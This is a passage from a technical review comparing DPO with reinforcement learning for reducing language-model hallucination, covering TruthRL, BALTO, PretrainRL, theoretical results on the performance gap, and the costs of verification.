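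After three rounds, iterative DPO gave as many correct answers as TruthRL. TruthRL was more truthful because it abstained on more of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong. A fourth round of DPO undid much of the progress, so developers using iterative DPO need a separate test to decide when to stop.

The comparison between DPO and TruthRL varies both the algorithm and the information available to the policy. TruthRL's reward teaches the policy that abstaining is better than a wrong answer on a question it sometimes gets right, which none of the DPO pairs teach.

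A fairer test in the paper used GRPO with the same division of questions into known and unknown, and rewarded abstention only on the unknown ones. Truthfulness was 11.7, close to the best round of iterative DPO and well above offline DPO. Fresh answers seem to account for about 60% of TruthRL's lead over offline DPO, and the three-level reward for the rest. This split is rough because the reward and the DPO pairs don't match exactly.

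#### A cheap verifier that ruined training

To save compute, the researchers also tried replacing the 70-billion-parameter judge with a simple rule for checking answers. On CRAG, the policy trained with the rule gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of questions, but its truthfulness was −3.6, compared with 37.2 with the large judge. The rule-trained policy therefore got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions.

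This is probably because a rule rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. For example, one question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer is a sentence stating that she has never won but has been nominated twice. The model answered "0", which the large judge accepted but a text-matching rule would probably reject.

Such mistakes change when it pays to answer. Suppose that the policy's answer is correct with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and never accepts a wrong one. The expected reward for answering is

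$$pa - (1-pa) = 2pa - 1$$

and abstaining earns 0. With a perfect verifier, the policy should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the verifier accepts only 60% of correct answers, the threshold rises to 83%. If it accepts half or fewer, abstaining is at least as good even when the policy is certain.

### DPO on corrected answers and during pretraining

Li and colleagues included DPO in their tests of BALTO. Their verifier found the hallucinations in Qwen3-8B's answers and corrected them with as few changes as possible. They used each corrected answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

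DPO raised faithfulness by only 5 to 12 points, to 72.8% on ConFiQA, 52.4% on RAGTruth and 41.4% on FinLLM-Eval, whereas GRPO with a single graded reward per answer exceeded 90% on all three. On RAGTruth, only 11.6% of the DPO model's answers had at least as many claims as the untrained model's. The DPO model's accuracy on ConFiQA fell from 70.6% to 62.0%. Supervised training on the corrected answers and on those that had needed no correction gave higher faithfulness than DPO on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval.

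How the researchers made the pairs may explain the shorter answers. Their instructions allowed the correcting model to delete a whole sentence as a last resort, so some preferred answers had fewer claims than the rejected ones. DPO could train the model to make fewer claims instead of getting facts right. In the image studies described earlier, ordinary DPO on corrected responses worked much better, so BALTO's result may reflect these pairs or the training settings more than DPO in general. Li and colleagues also did not test DPO with fresh answers, which would have been a stronger competitor.

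*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO instead of reinforcement learning for reasons of scale. It focuses on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of its facts by predicting text. If that text mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times more often than Brand B's blue ones, the model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. PretrainRL is designed to lower the probability of such popular but false answers and raise that of the true one.

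The facts come from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, which supplies the correct answers. To find false answers, Liu, Lv and colleagues take the model's most probable completions and remove the correct one. Each pair consists of the correct answer and one of these false ones. They argue that reinforcement learning with automatic checks would be too inefficient for the vast number of facts in pretraining, and that DPO suits their method of finding false answers. They did not test the efficiency claim by running such reinforcement learning for comparison.

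DPO was not enough by itself. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA from 16.3% to 13.1%, although it raised accuracy on a set of Wikidata facts from 24.0% to 38.5%. When the true answer starts out very improbable, DPO mainly makes the false answer less probable. The full method adds the usual next-token loss on the true answer, which raised accuracy to 48.6% on PopQA and 47.6% on the Wikidata facts, compared with 38.5% and 31.5% for the next-token loss alone.

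### When theory predicts a difference

The derivation of DPO suggests that it should reach the same policy as reinforcement learning with a reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that this holds with unlimited preference data if both models are expressive enough. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and the policy must be able to represent the best possible policy. If either falls short, the results can differ:

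| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | The reward model route is at least as good | Either route can win |

If a reward model misses part of the true reward, the policy is trained towards the wrong target. DPO avoids this by fitting the policy directly to the preferences. A separate reward model can help when it is accurate but the policy is limited. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy within those limits, while DPO finds the one that best fits the comparisons, which may not earn the most reward. Online sampling does not necessarily fix this problem with DPO. If the policy and reward model are limited in the same way, offline DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model perform equally well, and online DPO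 can outperform both in some cases.

For hallucination, this suggests that a verifier with search would help most when the policy lacks the facts, while a small scorer without documents could do more harm than good. The theory does not quite cover a verifier with search, though, because it compares two ways of learning from the same human preferences. Such a verifier adds new information and can also be used to choose the pairs for DPO.

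#### Limited data

Shi and colleagues also argue that a reward model can learn from fewer comparisons, because the policy has to learn something more complicated than the reward. In DPO's derivation, the best policy weights each token by a value $q$. For the last token, $q$ is the reward of the finished answer. For earlier tokens,

$$q(y_t) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{\,q(s)/\beta}\right]$$

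where $s$ is the next token, sampled from the reference model.

In the earlier example, the reference model ends the Bush answer with "2008" 60% of the time and "2009" 40% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.5$. A reward model only has to learn that "2009" is right and "2008" is wrong. The best policy must also give the words leading up to the year a value of 0.63, because they often end in a mistake. If an answer that omits the end date also earns a reward of 1, the policy should become more inclined to omit it. The size of that change depends on how often the reference model gets the year right, which has nothing to do with the date itself. Reinforcement learning has to teach the policy the same thing, but it can use unlimited rollouts, while offline DPO has only the labeled pairs.

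The researchers prove a gap in error between a separate reward model and DPO on a simplified task with two-token answers. Each answer has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward at the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $k\log d/n$ and DPO's in proportion to $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants.

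That advantage depends on fitting the reward model by searching for a small set of relevant features, which is generally impractical for large problems. The paper's practical method has a weaker guarantee, with an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is not enough to prove an advantage at the large sample sizes where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. So the theorem gives a plausible reason for DPO to need more data but doesn't show how large the effect is in real language models.

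The paper's experiments support the same conclusion. Using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and data on harmful answers, the researchers froze parts of the reward model or the policy to limit what it could learn. Training with a separate reward model worked better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model also judged answers better than DPO's implicit reward, especially when data was scarce. The researchers did not test hallucination.

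#### Model size

The policy also has to produce some good answers before online training can reinforce them. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 32.5% of the problems when trained with a version of GRPO, which was slightly worse than the best offline methods and cost 46 times as much. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with the same method solved 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised training and about 50% for DPO. The paper's explanation is that the larger model found enough correct solutions to learn from.

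Changing the DPO loss made much less difference. In 100 runs of 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, none was significantly better than ordinary DPO. Only SimPO, which uses no reference model, differed significantly, and it was worse. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO was the best offline method. Results from one model size may therefore not carry over to another. This is a reason for caution about the hallucination studies, most of which used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

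### Which conditions favor each route

#### Reusing the scorer

Training a scorer is more worthwhile when there are more answers to score. If a search-based check cost 10 cents per answer (a made-up price), checking 500,000 rollouts during reinforcement learning would cost $50,000, and checking 40,000 candidates for DPO would cost $4,000. Labeling 20,000 answers to train a scorer would cost $2,000, plus the cost of training, and the scorer could then rate the rollouts cheaply.

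The scorer could also serve several training runs, or choose pairs for DPO. A set of DPO pairs is harder to reuse, because policies learn less from text that another model wrote. But the scorer also becomes less reliable as the policy changes and errors become rarer, which limits its reuse. If developers plan a single short run and already have a good verifier, training a scorer may not be worth the effort.

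#### Price and speed of verification

DPO suits checks that are slow or need people, because training doesn't have to wait for the results and the number of checks is fixed in advance, while reinforcement learning suits checks that are fast and accurate. The collapse in TruthRL shows the danger of choosing a check for speed alone. An unreliable check can also damage DPO, but developers can inspect a fixed set of pairs before training on it.

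#### Length of answers

Pairs of whole answers become less informative as answers get longer. If each claim independently has a 75% chance of being right, the best and worst of ten answers with 10 claims each would differ by about 40 percentage points in precision. With 50 claims each, the gap would shrink to about 19 points, and the best answer would still contain about 8 false claims, while the worst would contain about 33 true ones. Real errors cluster, which widens the gap, but the preferred answer would usually still contain mistakes.

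Short answers need little more than a score for the whole answer. For long answers, developers can reward individual claims or tokens during reinforcement learning, or correct and mask the errors before DPO. Both require a verifier or scorer to locate the errors.

#### Fresh answers

The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues and by Wei, Yang and colleagues support using fresh answers, but the policy doesn't need new ones at every step. Developers can alternate between generating answers with the policy, scoring them and training with DPO. The scorer and the policy can then use the same GPUs at different times, so training needs no more memory than ordinary DPO. However, the scorer must stay available until the last round, and TruthRL's fourth-round results show that more rounds are not always better.

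Developers of released models have not settled on one method. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares offline DPO, online DPO and ways of combining them for general preference training. There is less public information about training with fine-grained factuality scores. Li and colleagues cite Baichuan-M3, a 2026 medical model, as an example of using the correctness of individual claims to improve faithfulness.
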